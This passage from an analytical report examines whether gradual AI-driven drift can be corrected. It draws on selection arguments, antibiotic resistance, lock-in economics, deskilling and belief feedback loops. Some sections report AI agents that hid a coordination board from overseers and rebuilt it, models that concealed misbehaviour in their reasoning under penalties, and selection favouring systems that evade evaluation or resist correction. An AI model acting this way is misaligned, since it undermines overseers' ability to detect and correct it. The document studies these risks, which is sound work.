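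Hendrycks predicts from this that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, meaning they will spread at people's expense whether or not they intend to. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually do better for its owner, and others will copy it. Some agents will become part of power grids or financial systems, where people can't easily switch them off. He adds that selection depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years, and that AI systems could pass through very many generations in a human lifetime.

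The three conditions show that some selection will occur, but they don't determine its direction. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers illustrates this. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage by making some websites require it and by stopping users from removing it. People still left it for browsers they preferred because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft retired it in 2022.

His definition of selfishness is also broad. He says an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts a system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems. Many useful tools meet that standard, so selection for selfishness in this sense needn't favour systems that resist correction.

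Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could stop natural selection by preventing competition. He also describes an optimistic scenario in which one trustworthy laboratory supplies nearly all advanced AI and its researchers' intentions shape how the systems behave. He thinks this scenario is highly improbable because competing firms and armies will want different systems and will have reason to loosen the constraints on them.

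### Culling groups of agents

Anderson (2026) applies selection to whole groups of agents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, published in August. He argues that any process that culls groups of rogue agents will favour those with the most persistent goals, whether overseers cull the groups deliberately or something else breaks them up by chance. He expects the surviving groups to be more covert and persistent, and therefore more ambitious.

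The arithmetic of the sweeps supports the claim that selection favours persistent groups, as long as the groups differ and whatever helped one survive carries over to later ones. The inference that persistent groups will also be ambitious is weaker, since a group might last precisely because it wants little and gives nobody a reason to look for it.

Anderson's evidence for selection is a single episode. When OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, they coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. The agents clearly recovered, but recovery doesn't require selection. Agents that were stuck on the same task and needed the same help might return to the same resting point, rebuilding a board after every clearing, even if the clearings didn't change them at all. To show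 selection, someone would have to compare many such boards and find that those that survived a clearing were better hidden than the rest, and that later boards resembled them.

Anderson says the incident is mixed evidence for his wider claim that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Agents sought one another out after getting stuck, as he would expect if hard goals push agents to look for help. But the group kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to its cybersecurity tests.

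He also suggests how a habit could pass from one group to the next. Accounts of the incident will almost certainly enter the training data of later models, and some OpenAI models interacted with the group during their training. He doesn't expect a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency with each generation of models.

### When dependence on people favours helpful behaviour

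In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when natural selection would favour such kindness. The direction of selection depends on what people do, so the paper amounts to a conditional reply to Hendrycks.

The model follows competing lineages of AI systems. The members of a lineage share a policy, and often the same weights and infrastructure. In every cycle of training and deployment, each member either gives up a share c of its resources to serve people or uses them all to make more copies. With probability p, a failure strikes all members of the lineage at once, and they survive only if something restores them. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability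 1 − s. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, and h is its capacity to do this divided by people's capacity.

Selection favours the lineage that grows fastest over many cycles. If people offer no rewards between failures and s is above one half, the share of helpful behaviour in that lineage is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1.

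If failures occur in 2 percent of cycles and helping takes up 10 percent of resources, the winning lineage helps a fifth of the time, provided that people identify helpful systems perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself. Helping slows its growth in ordinary cycles, but a lineage that never helped would have no one to restore it after its first failure. If people identify helpful systems correctly 95 percent of the time, the winning lineage helps about 15 percent of the time, and at 85 percent accuracy it never helps. Even with perfect accuracy, it never helps once its own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of people's capacity to restore it.

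Dependence on people therefore does not by itself favour helpful systems. If people restore every system alike, a helpful lineage bears the burden of helping, while all its rivals also benefit from a more prosperous humanity. Rewards in ordinary cycles can favour helping much more strongly than rescue after rare failures. If people could identify helpful systems perfectly, a bonus worth 10 percent of a system's ordinary growth would outweigh the burden of helping, and selection would favour lineages that always help.

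Lo and Zhao also describe how the incentive to help can erode. Investing in its own recovery may become more productive for a lineage than helping, in which case helping drops to zero at once instead of declining gradually. A growing number of AI systems may share a fixed amount of human help, leaving each with too little to matter. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and those who don't check still get much of the benefit.

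Their results on control bear most directly on correction. When evaluation is imperfect, moderate penalties favour systems that comply, but very strong ones can favour systems that only appear to comply or that evade the evaluation. They cite an experiment in which trainers penalised misbehaviour visible in the models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it. If restrictions on deployment succeed but people later lift them, helpful behaviour gradually disappears unless something else continues to reward it.

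The figures above are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that each system in a lineage chooses independently whether to help, which lets the lineage reduce its risk by having some members help and others not. Copies of one model often act alike, however, and a lineage whose members all make the same choice does best by committing to a single behaviour. In the example with no self-restoration, selection would then favour helping only if people were right more than 99.4 percent of the time, though above that level the lineage would always help. The model also treats people's willingness to check as inherited, with generations of 25 to 30 years, whereas real people can change their minds much faster.

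### Two attempts to reverse antibiotic resistance

Bacteria have no goals, so they are a good test of how long persistence produced by selection lasts. An antibiotic works like a sweep in which resistant bacteria are the persistent form. To undo resistance, doctors can prescribe less of the drug and hope that susceptible bacteria outgrow the resistant ones. This should work if resistance has a *fitness cost*, meaning that resistant bacteria multiply more slowly than susceptible ones when the drug is absent.

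Martin Sundqvist and colleagues tested this in Kronoberg County in southern Sweden. Their paper, *Little evidence for reversibility of trimethoprim resistance after a drastic reduction* (2010), describes a voluntary restriction on trimethoprim, a common treatment for urinary infections, from October 2004 to September 2006. A neighbouring county that didn't cut its use served as a comparison.

Finland had acted earlier and on a national scale. Its use of erythromycin, a macrolide antibiotic, tripled during the 1980s. *Erythromycin Resistance in Group A Strep* reports that resistance in the bacteria that cause strep throat rose from 5 percent in 1988 to 13 percent in 1990. In 1991, national guidelines recommended that doctors prescribe fewer macrolides. Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues (1997), in *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics*, tracked the results in 39,247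 samples of the bacteria from throats and wounds.

| | Kronoberg | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Trimethoprim | Macrolides |
| Bacteria | *E. coli*, mostly from urine | Group A streptococci |
| Cut in use | 85% for two years | 43% from 1991 to 1992, then roughly steady |
| Resistance | Almost unchanged after two years | 16.5% in 1992, 8.6% in 1996 |
| Compared with | A neighbouring county | Earlier years |

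The county that cut its use by twice as much therefore saw almost no benefit. Reviews disagree on whether the small change was a rise or a fall. Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, reports a slight fall in Kronoberg and a slight rise in the neighbouring county, while *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* reports a slight rise in Kronoberg. According to *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)*, a statistical test found no significant change in trend at the time of the restriction.

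#### Why the results differed

Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010), in *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*, give two reasons for the Swedish result. In laboratory tests, trimethoprim resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness only slightly, so susceptible bacteria had little advantage when the drug was gone. Trimethoprim-resistant bacteria were also often resistant to other drugs. Of 320 trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* samples, 78 percent also resisted ampicillin. Whenever a doctor prescribed ampicillin, it killed susceptible competitors and spared many of the bacteria that the county was trying to get rid of, an effect biologists call *co-selection*.

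*Use of other antimicrobial drugs is associated with trimethoprim resistance* supports the second reason, because patients who had often taken drugs such as amoxicillin, a close relative of ampicillin, were more likely to carry bacteria resistant to trimethoprim. But co-selection can't be the whole explanation, because a thesis on the trial, *Antibiotic Resistance and Population Dynamics of Escherichia coli*, reports that resistance to trimethoprim alone did not fall either. Those bacteria had no protection from the other drugs, so their persistence suggests that the low fitness cost also played a part.

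One would expect the Finnish decline if macrolide resistance reduces the fitness of streptococci more. But the evidence for that is indirect, because a national comparison with earlier years can't rule out that a resistant strain was dying out for another reason.

The length of the trials could also matter. Strama's press release *Ingen hejdad resistensutveckling mot antibiotika trots minskad förbrukning av läkemedel* (2007), issued when the Swedish trial ended, suggested that two years might be too short for a small disadvantage of resistance to show. Finnish resistance rose to 19 percent in 1993, the year after use had dropped, and only then began to fall, so someone who had stopped looking at the end of 1993 would have concluded that the policy had failed.

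But more time doesn't always help. Pennings notes that England cut its use of trimethoprim from 2015 to 2023, and resistance declined only very slowly. British doctors cut prescriptions of sulfonamides, another group of antibiotics, by 97 percent between 1991 and 1999, yet resistance in *E. coli* from urinary infections in London rose from 39.2 to 45.8 percent. The species of bacteria doesn't explain these results, because when 16 European countries prescribed fewer quinolones, a different class of drug, resistance in *E. coli* fell in 15 of them.

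Resistance can disappear quickly when it puts a microbe at a disadvantage in the absence of the drug. After Vietnam stopped using piperaquine as its main malaria drug in 2020, resistance in the parasite dropped from over 80 percent to nearly zero in a year and a half. Denmark banned the antibiotic avoparcin on farms in 1995, and resistance in one bacterium from chickens fell from about 75 percent to 20 percent in two years and eventually to below 5 percent. Pennings chose such cases to show that reversal is possible and warns that failed attempts may go unpublished, so these cases don't establish how often reversal works.

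An overseer of AI agents would face the same two questions about the slow scripts. A delay of a few minutes barely affects a firm, so the scripts won't disappear when audits end. And if the delay is in the same configuration file as settings that make the agents faster, firms will copy the file for the speed and get the delay with it. The overseer could publish a version of the file that keeps the useful settings and removes the delay.

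### Where selection loses its grip

A sweep that removes every copy leaves nothing to select. Repeated sweeps can remove nearly every copy if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. Without regrowth, the 1,000 persistent agents in the example would fall to about one after ten sweeps. Using different kinds of checks also helps, because few agents can withstand all of them. If 1 percent of agents can withstand one check, and 1 percent can independently withstand another, only about 1 in 10,000 can withstand both.

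Doctors treat tuberculosis with combinations of drugs for this reason, and resistance can evolve when a patient interrupts treatment. In the early 1990s, nearly a fifth of New York City's tuberculosis cases were resistant to several drugs. The city hired staff to watch patients take their medicine every day and improved infection control in hospitals, shelters and its main jail. Cases fell, and resistant cases fell faster than the rest, but it is hard to say how much of this came from more thorough treatment and how much from better infection control.

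Selection also fails when copies don't inherit what helped their predecessors survive. In the sweep example, each sweep makes persistent agents five times as common relative to the others, so a rare persistent variant can't spread if fewer than one in five of its copies stay persistent. If half of them do, the variant's share rises to about 38 percent and stops there. An agent that starts each task from a clean copy inherits nothing from earlier agents unless it reads notes, code or messages they left behind.

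Developers have more control over this selection than doctors have over bacteria, because they can decide what to copy. If a developer rebuilds the population from a checked original after every sweep, the agents that survived the sweep are not copied. This removes the habit only if the original is free of it. But a developer who copies whichever agents pass a test will spread whatever passes it, including a delay that hides an automatic approval. Where several hundred firms choose their own agents, a single firm that keeps copying its survivors can preserve the form of the habit that survives sweeps, and other firms may bring it back by borrowing that firm's agents.

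## Costs of reversal that rise with time

A correction that people can afford this year may be too expensive in five years, even if the collective behaves no worse in the meantime. The cost can rise because people keep adding things that suit a convention while it lasts. This is why the estimated price of Sweden's switch to driving on the right rose more than tenfold between 1943 and 1959. A convention alone would not raise the cost, because the threshold in the coordination game would be the same in the tenth year as in the first.

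*Path dependence* means that present options depend on the order of earlier choices, some of which may have been accidents. It makes a practice harder to leave when each adoption makes the practice more attractive to the next member. A *ratchet* is a process whose steps are easier to take than to undo, usually because later steps depend on earlier ones. Either can end in *lock-in*, a state that persists because leaving it would require more than those able to leave are willing to give up.

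### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of path dependence in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Each user picks the technology that offers them more at that moment and keeps it for good. Both technologies improve with use, because their makers learn from experience and other people start to supply training and compatible products.

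Suppose the users are software firms choosing a review tool. Tool A approves changes by itself, and tool B prepares them for a human reader. Each firm values its favourite tool 5 units more than the other, and each earlier adoption of a tool adds 1 unit to its value. If n_A firms already use A and n_B use B, a firm that prefers B switches to A when

n_A > n_B + 5

which means when A leads by at least 6. A firm that prefers A switches to B if B has the same lead.

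Until one tool leads by 6 users, every firm picks the tool it prefers, so the lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each choice. On average, it takes 36 firms for either tool to get that far ahead. From then on, every firm chooses the leader, whichever tool it prefers. Arthur proved that one technology must eventually capture the market in this way, but the order in which firms arrive decides which one. If the first two firms happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds.

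Suppose an overseer offers firms a subsidy to use B. When A leads by 6, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough to persuade the next firm that prefers B to choose it. After another hundred firms have chosen A, its lead is 106, and the same kind of firm would need more than 101. If earlier adoptions added nothing to a tool's value, a subsidy of slightly more than 5 would persuade any firm at any time.

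The market can also settle on the worse technology. In an example from Arthur's paper, all users have the same preferences. The first user gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B. Each adoption of A raises its payoff by 0.1, while each adoption of B would raise B's by 0.3. Everyone chooses A, because B stays at 4 until someone adopts it. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if the same people had chosen it.

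Nobody in the model owns or promotes either technology, so the resistance is structural, with no opponent behind it. Jedlička lists path dependence among the mechanisms that accounts of gradual disempowerment neglect. The random order of arrival is a reason to take this seriously, because two collectives with the same members and incentives could end up in different states.

The result depends on popularity continuing to add value. If a tool could never gain more than 4 units from having many users, the preference of 5 would always outweigh that gain. Firms would keep choosing their favourites, and each tool would keep about half the market. Users in Arthur's model also never reconsider their choice. If firms replaced their review tools every few years, an overseer would have repeated chances to persuade them, although each firm would still have to give up the advantages of the popular tool.

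### Steps that rest on earlier steps

A ratchet can trap a firm that has no competitors and no need to match anyone. Suppose a firm in the sign-off example stops having engineers read changes. The next year, it lets its agents make much larger changes, since no person has to follow them. It then drops the explanatory comments written for human readers, and later reorganises its staff so that nobody is responsible for knowing any part of the code. If the firm now orders its engineers to read every change, they will face huge, unexplained changes to code that none of them knows, so the firm has to undo the later steps before it can undo the first.

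Changes to a protein become harder to reverse over time, although protein evolution has no goal. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a mutation can replace one amino acid with another. In *Contingency and entrenchment in protein evolution under purifying selection* (2015), Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin simulated the evolution of a bacterial protein, using a program that predicts how each replacement affects the protein's stability. Selection in the simulation removed harmful changes and didn't favour any improvement.

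The mutations that became established made almost no difference when they first appeared, and neither would reversing one straight away. But as further mutations accumulated, reversing the early one became increasingly harmful. Shah and colleagues call this *entrenchment*. It happens because some later mutations are harmless only in a protein that already has the earlier one.

Such dependence was rare among random mutations, whose effects on stability mostly added up, but it was more common among the mutations that became established. A change that would do damage by itself can survive if an earlier change compensates for it, so dependent changes are overrepresented among the survivors. The same could happen in a firm's software. An engineer who tested a random sample of possible changes might conclude that changes hardly interact, even though the ones the firm has kept interact a great deal.

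*Pervasive contingency and entrenchment in a billion years of Hsp90 evolution* (Starr, Flynn and colleagues, 2018) provides laboratory evidence that evolutionary changes can be harmful to reverse. The researchers reconstructed an ancient version of a yeast protein and identified 98 amino acids that had changed since. When they put the ancestral amino acids back into the modern protein one at a time, the vast majority made the yeast less fit.

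The ancestral protein had worked with all of those amino acids together. This kind of ratchet blocks a gradual return, but it need not block a return made all at once. A firm that had kept its old code, tools and staff arrangements could restore them all together, but it would lose every useful change it had made since, and this loss also grows with time.

### When correction stops being worth it

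A rising cost leads to lock-in only if the reasons for paying it don't rise as well. Suppose that a correction would prevent harm worth 50, and that it costs 5 at first but twice as much every year. The cost might double if the amount of code that nobody has read doubles each year. The last column of the table shows what the correction would be worth if the harm doubled too:

| Year | Cost of correction | Worth, if the harm is constant | Worth, if the harm doubles yearly |
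|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 400 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 800 |

With constant harm, the correction pays through year 3 and no longer pays in year 4. If the harm doubles along with the cost, the correction is always worth ten times what it costs. In general, if the cost is multiplied by g each year and the harm by h, the correction pays as long as

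5 × g^t < 50 × h^t

If the cost doubles while the harm grows by half each year, the people concerned have about eight years instead of three.

People decide whether to make a correction based on the harm they perceive. Suppose the harm doubles every year, but people judge it by a report from year 0. In year 4 they will refuse to spend 80 to prevent a harm they believe is 50 but is actually 800. Delayed reports can have the same effect, even if they keep coming. If people always see the harm as it was three years earlier, correction still looks worthwhile, but only slightly. With a four-year delay it never does, because the harm they see is always smaller than the current cost of correcting it.

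Lock-in therefore requires the cost of correction to exceed either the perceived harm or what people can pay. In the last column, a correction in year 10 would be worth 51,200 and cost 5,120. If no firm or regulator has 5,120 to spend, the drift is effectively uncorrectable, even though everybody can see that correcting it would be worth the cost.

Sceptics who doubt that drift resists correction are partly right, because drift that becomes obviously disastrous also gives people more reason to spend money on stopping it. The harms most likely to become locked in are moderate and steady, or noticeable only to people who no longer check for them.

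### The economists' objection to lock-in

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that an early accident had fixed an inferior layout. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. The layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936 was supposedly faster, but few people adopted it.

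In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined the evidence that Dvorak's layout is better than QWERTY and found it weak. Much of the case for Dvorak's layout rested on a poorly controlled wartime experiment by the US Navy, and Dvorak was then one of the Navy's experts on such studies. In a more careful government test in 1956, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. Typists who spent comparable time practising on QWERTY improved more. If the two layouts are about equally good, QWERTY is an example of an accidental choice that lasted but was not a mistake.

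In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists without making anyone worse off, as when a country drives on the left because it always has. In the second, people regret the choice, but they couldn't have known better when they made it, and changing it now would cost more than it would gain. The third requires an avoidable error, in which people end up with a worse option even though they could have known about a better one and had a feasible way to get it.

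They argue that only the third degree shows that a market has failed, and they doubt that anyone has documented a clear case. If a better option is worth more than the cost of moving to it, someone can usually make money by arranging the move. For example, the owner of a better keyboard could rent out machines cheaply or pay for typists' training.

The figures in the table show the limits of this objection. Suppose the harm is constant and nobody could have detected it before year 4. People would then sensibly decline to pay 80 to prevent a harm of 50. This is second-degree path dependence. An economist would find no market failure, but the harm of 50 remains, which gives anyone who wants to prevent lock-in a reason to look for drift sooner. If people instead knew about the harm in year 0 and let it continue because they couldn't agree on who should pay the 5, the error was avoidable and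 the path dependence would be third-degree.

The argument about profit also depends on who suffers the harm. An entrepreneur with a better review tool can charge firms for preventing faults that would hurt them. If firms would have passed the harm on to the public, she can't easily charge the public for preventing it, so nobody may profit from selling a correction that is worth making.

Laboratory work supports the critics on one point. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had small groups of volunteers choose repeatedly between two platforms, each of which became more valuable when others used it. The groups did not get stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a head start. People can therefore abandon a worse platform for a better one without an overseer, at least when there are only a few of them. But small groups reach a critical mass most easily, and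 the volunteers didn't have to replace equipment or relearn a skill to switch. The experiment tests whether people can coordinate on the better option, but it doesn't show what they do when switching gets harder every year.

### Skills that people stop using

Correction often requires people to take back a task that AI has been doing. If they get worse at the task while they rely on AI, taking it back becomes harder, and the people who lose the skill may be the ones who would have noticed that something was wrong.

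The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first hundred at each clinic, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

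Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. After its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but after adjusting for age and sex, the estimated odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower in the second period.

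The researchers suspect that doctors who regularly use AI become less attentive when they work without it. But the number of examinations at the four clinics also rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI, warned that this extra work could have affected the results (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

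Two other results are also reasons for caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. A loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain this. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could have lowered both later rates, with and without AI, although after adjustment the difference between the assisted examinations and the earlier ones was too small to rule out chance. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

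#### Whether the skill comes back

A Norwegian trial has since measured what happens after AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

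| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. But the two trials counted different things, and overlooked small growths would affect the Polish figure more than the Norwegian one.

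Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in design that could reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors' attention might drop while they use AI routinely and recover once they stop. The loss would then be a temporary difficulty of correction rather than a lasting barrier to it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on AI much, since it didn't improve their results even while they had it.

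Okumura and colleagues followed a larger group of 53 doctors, who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Those who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues note that what doctors learn in three years may hide any loss of skill due to AI.

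The evidence for lasting skill loss is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one. In a reply to letters about their work, three of the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

Doctors in all these studies also kept examining patients themselves. In the sign-off case, the engineers have stopped reading code, and after some years many will have left. Their replacements may never have learned to review a change without help. A study of experienced people who take a few months' break from a tool can't measure that kind of loss.

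In one of those letters, which has the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and shift their attention elsewhere. They consider this dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and testing staff separately with and without it.

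Such practice could be a cheap way to stop the cost of reversal from rising. In the earlier table, suppose a firm could hold the cost of correction at 5 by spending 1 a year for its engineers to read some changes unaided. After four years it would have spent 4, and a correction would still cost 5 instead of 80. But the firm would have to keep up this practice before it had any sign of trouble, and the practice would take engineers' time that the firm was trying to save.

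### Beliefs that return to those who supplied them

People who keep their skills may still stop wanting to correct something. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that feedback between language models and their users can lead both to a lasting false belief. The models learn from what people write, people adopt what the models tell them, and developers train new models on what those people then write.

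Their mathematical model has a group of people and one AI adviser, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each period, every person makes a measurement with some random error, then tells the adviser their current estimate and how confident they are in it. The adviser combines these estimates and announces the result, and the people combine the announcement with their own measurements.

The trouble is that the announcement already contains each person's earlier opinion. A person who treats it as independent evidence counts that opinion twice, and the adviser repeats the error when it treats the next round of reports as fresh. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's. With N − 1 people, each trip from the people to the adviser and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

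(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group settles on a false value with certainty. A group of 100 people reaches the limit of 1 when both weights are only 0.1.

Suppose the adviser's weight is 0.1 and the people's is 0.2. The recycled confidence then doubles with each round trip, while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate. After ten round trips, an opinion from the first period counts about a thousand times as much as it did originally. The contrary evidence needed to change the group's mind also doubles with each round trip, as the cost of correction did in the table. The group's final belief depends mainly on the errors in its earliest measurements.

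Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but their equations allow it to be reversed. If people reduced the weight they give to the adviser from 0.2 to 0.05, the recycled confidence would halve with each round trip. About ten round trips would undo ten doublings, and the measurements would eventually bring everyone back to the truth. The group is therefore stuck only while its trust in the adviser stays high, though it may have no reason to lower that trust while everyone agrees. Real people may also give less weight to each opinion as the number of opinions grows, and they check facts elsewhere, both of which push the multiplier on each round trip below 1.

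#### How far the evidence supports the loop

To see whether language models behave this way, the researchers gave 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano opinions taken from an online debating forum. An "authority" running on the same model read all the opinions and announced a summary, which the agents treated as expert advice. After 200 rounds, nearly all the agents held similar views, and on each of four topics the group ended near one extreme of the range. But the agents never received any new evidence, so the simulation shows how they came to agree but not whether they would have resisted a correction.

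A later test gives more reason to be cautious about using language models in place of people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read comments on three topics. When the models started from a participant's real opinion, five of the six showed no systematic bias in one direction. All six failed when they had to make up the starting opinion. They also changed their simulated opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. The agents in the 200-round simulation began with real opinions, but from the second round on they responded to simulated ones.

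Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 real conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three model updates for which they had data. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

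The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A loss of variety would also be much less serious than lock-in, because people who write about similar things may still change their minds when they hear a good argument.

The loop may be stronger among AI agents without people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines populations of agents that all run on one language model, in which earlier agents' recommendations accumulate and influence later choices. As in Arthur's model, popular options can become more popular even though the options themselves stay the same, and here the language model stays the same too. The paper also cites an experiment in which groups that included people kept more variety in the stories they revised than AI-only groups did. If that result holds more widely, a collective with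 many people would lock in more slowly than one with none.

### Lock-in that somebody designs

In the cases so far, nobody has wanted the state to last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider the opposite case, in which powerful people try to make an institution permanent. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

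The institution would first have to keep an exact record of its goal. Computers can do this by storing several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted before the next check, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. More copies in different places would reduce the chance further.

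To preserve its values, an institution would need AI systems that stayed loyal as they learned about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for each difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of a system with the original values, tell it what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. An extremely cautious institution could even forbid any thinking that might change its values. It would also need enough power to keep others from building rival institutions or weapons of mass destruction. The argument is about feasibility, and it depends on someone first solving the problem of giving AI systems a chosen goal.

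An institution built to last would resist correction deliberately, and could do so even when correction cost less than the harm. Suppose instead that nobody designed the collective, and a new tool that explained unread code to engineers cut the cost of correction in year 4 from 80 to 20. Correction would be worthwhile again, and nothing in the collective would try to suppress the tool, whereas an institution built to last could foresee it and ban it.

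The two kinds of lock-in may become harder to tell apart. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that the world's values could stabilise by default, without much effort by anyone. This might happen if people had invented all the important technologies and no longer died of old age, and if AI systems could serve any goal equally well and with few resources. New inventions and new generations have often broken up arrangements that nobody had the power to change deliberately. In the discussion of gradual disempowerment, Tom counted longer lives as a protection against cultural drift, but they would also make any drift that had already happened harder to reverse.

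## People and organisations that gain from the drift

A *vested interest* is a person or organisation that gains from the present state and would lose if it were corrected. Vested interests can deliberately resist correction even if they didn't cause the drift and no AI system helps them. For example, a company that sells automatic approval might try to suppress a tool that would make correction easier. The sceptic may be right that only something with an aim can oppose a correction and that the collective has none, but its members and the people around it do have aims.

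In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom argues for waiting partly because everyone would have a strong incentive to act if everyone stood to lose. But he finds another scenario much more convincing, in which most people lose their influence while the few who own capital and control AI systems keep theirs. These few don't have to seize anything, because markets and culture produce this outcome if nobody interferes. If he is right, the most likely kind of drift leaves some powerful people better off than everyone else and with less reason to help reverse it.

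### Why a few large losers can defeat many small winners

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a small group can get its way against a much larger one that has more at stake in total. A new rule protects people whether or not they helped bring it about, so each of them has a reason to leave the work to others. But someone with a large enough stake may find it worthwhile to pay for a campaign alone.

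Suppose five companies sell the agents that review code, and an order to restore human reading would cost each of them $10 million a year. It would also save each of a million users $100 a year by preventing faults. In total, the users would gain $100 million a year and the companies would lose $50 million. Suppose also that either side can shift the chance of the order by 20 percentage points for every $1 million it spends on lobbying.

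Suppose there are five companies and a million users. A company that spends $1 million expects to save $2 million, so it will contribute even if the other four don't. A user who gave $10 would expect to gain only a fiftieth of a cent from it, so none of the users contributes.

Olson also described how large groups overcome this. They can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as insurance or professional training, and spend the fees on politics. A union or consumer association that already exists for such reasons could campaign for the order. So could a bank that loses $20 million a year to faults, since it has enough at stake to act alone. Olson's argument is about who organises, which matters less in an election, where the million users have a million votes.

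Kulveit and colleagues describe a feedback loop that would strengthen such opposition over time. Companies that gain by replacing people with AI can spend part of the gain on influencing policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more people and gain more. In the example, if the companies' sales of review agents doubled, the order would cost each company $20 million a year, and $1 million of lobbying would then save it $4 million.

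### A correction that most people would welcome afterwards

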